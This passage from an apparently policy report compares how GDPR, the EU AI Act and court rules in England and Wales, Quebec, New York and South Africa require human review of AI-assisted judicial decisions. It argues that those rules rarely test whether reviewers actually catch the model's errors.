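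The wider differences mean that similar defendants got different sentences depending on who judged them, though they don't prove that the average sentence got worse. Letting reviewers override a consistent model can likewise make the outcome depend partly on who reviews the case. The comparison isn't exact, because these judges were setting sentences, not checking a model's answers. If a court reviews only one kind of outcome, such as refusals, the reviewers' mistakes would all fall on that kind of case.

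In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that the flaws in human judgment don't show that a machine would do better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a serious objection to replacing judges in custody or criminal cases, but it has little force when the decision is whether a debt file contains the defendant's address.

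The last argument against required review is that a referee's signature can make a decision seem more authoritative than the review behind it justifies. Under the Nevada plan, a referee who agrees with the model signs the decision. One who disagrees has to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. The investigation may be meant to improve the tool, but it makes agreeing easier. A claimant who sees the signature may think a person has considered the case and decide not to appeal.

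This is an argument against review that nobody measures. In experiments, reviewers don't approve everything, but many of their overrides are mistakes. A court that can't show that its reviewers catch errors should at least be honest about what they do, for example by telling the parties that software made the decision and that staff check one in fifty.

Courts also have alternatives to reviewing every case. Huq proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision," which people could enforce in court and would cover due process, privacy and discrimination. Crootof describes a plan in Estonia for an algorithm to decide contract claims of up to €7,000, with a right to appeal to a human judge. This probably never happened, and Avery says only that Estonia has "allegedly" tried it. Appeals cost less than reviewing every case and provide a person who listens. But like any review on request,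 they don't help people who never respond.

### How the rules turn these reasons into duties

Most rules on AI in courts are based on accountability, so they make a person responsible for the decision. They differ on who that person has to be, and few address how well that person checks the model's work.

The broadest European rule requires a human to be involved, but not necessarily a lawyer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that Article 22 comes with no guidance on how to judge the quality of the human review. That review also happens after the automated decision, so it may come too late to count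 as expert review as this report defines it.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk any AI system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance and override its output. Courts that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

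The Act therefore requires a competent person, who need not be a judge or even a lawyer. Unusually, it mentions over-reliance, but it sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) argues that lawyers may defer to fluent but invented output, which would leave the guarantees in both the GDPR and the AI Act largely formal.

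The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for this class of systems, until December 2027 at the latest. A court buying a tool should check the current timetable before assuming its supplier already has to comply.

England and Wales require a judge to make judicial decisions. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on October 9, 2026, commits the courts to using AI to support those decisions and not to replace them. The judge who issued it, Sir Colin Birss, is open to the technology. In 2023, he described putting a paragraph from ChatGPT into a judgment and called the tool "jolly useful."

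According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement bars AI from deciding the outcome of a case or replacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the main duty that the responsible "judicial office holder" must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. That term includes magistrates, most of whom are volunteers without legal qualifications, so even this strict rule doesn't guarantee review by a legal expert.

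The rule is also hard to follow literally, because a judge would have to listen to the whole hearing again to verify every line of an AI transcript. The courts' pilot projects tested how much human checking the tools need, and most rules don't require such tests. The next step would be to publish the results and set a different level of checking for each task.

Quebec's rules are much stricter. As Lee explains, its courts wrote their guidelines after a newspaper reported that a judge's decision cited fake cases. Judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do administrative work, and to find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it for legal reasoning or to analyze facts or evidence, determine the outcome, or draft the reasons for a decision.

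This avoids most of the problems of review, because the judge does the legal work and there is no proposed decision to check. It also gives up most of the time savings. The guidelines make the judge responsible for every error, but this is hard to enforce because judges don't have to disclose that they used AI. A losing party may never find out unless a citation turns out to be fake.

Canadian law has a test for whether a judge really decided a case. In *Cojocaru*, a trial judge had copied large parts of the plaintiffs' written arguments almost word for word. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying alone doesn't invalidate a judgment. The party challenging it has to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge failed to think about the issues and decide them independently.

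Lee thinks that a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test, but if a judge may copy from one side's lawyers, a judge who studied the file and then adopted an AI draft might pass. The test at least depends on what the judge did, not only on the signature. But courts apply it one case at a time, after the harm is done, and a party who doesn't know how the judge worked will struggle to show that a judgment fails it.

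New York's court policy is less strict about who does the checking. CADE Project's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use* reports that judges and staff remain solely responsible for their work and must carefully review and revise AI-generated content. The policy requires training for all employees, which should help, but completing a course doesn't show that someone can find a model's errors.

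South African courts have only begun to consider the question. Polity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026) describes *FJL v TGO*, in which Judge Opperman of the Johannesburg High Court agreed with the main ruling but wrote a separate opinion, partly about AI. Opperman wants the judiciary to control how courts develop, buy and use AI systems, so that human oversight and independent judicial reasoning stay central. A separate opinion doesn't create a binding duty, but this one addresses control over the systems themselves, which the other rules mostly leave out. That control matters because whoever buys a system and writes its instructions can influence thousands of decisions before any reviewer sees one.

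| Rule or ruling | Who has to be involved | How it deals with the quality of review |
|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 22** | A human | No guidance |
| **EU AI Act** | A competent, trained person | Requires conditions for good oversight, but no minimum catch rate |
| **England and Wales** | A judge or other judicial office holder | Pilots tested how much checking is needed |
| **Quebec** | A judge, who must do the reasoning | Relies on the judge, with no duty to disclose AI use |
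| **New York** | A judge or court employee | Requires training and careful review |
| ***FJL v TGO*** | Judges, who should also control the systems | Sets no test |
| ***Phillips v. Parlade*** | Doesn't decide | Doesn't decide |

The same tool can be acceptable under one of these rules and forbidden under another. A judge in Quebec couldn't use Learned Hand's tool to draft the reasons for a ruling, however carefully they checked the draft. In England, it would depend on whether the draft had replaced the judge's own reasoning, which nobody can tell from a signed order. A judge who recorded a provisional decision before opening the draft would have some evidence that it hadn't.

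A court could follow most of these rules and still miss most of the model's errors, because a reviewer can be qualified, trained and fully responsible but still be bad at finding them. A better rule would require the court to test its reviewers with planted errors and publish the results for each tool. Parties could then see how often reviewers catch a tool's errors, and an appeal court could consider this when someone claimed that nobody had properly checked their case.
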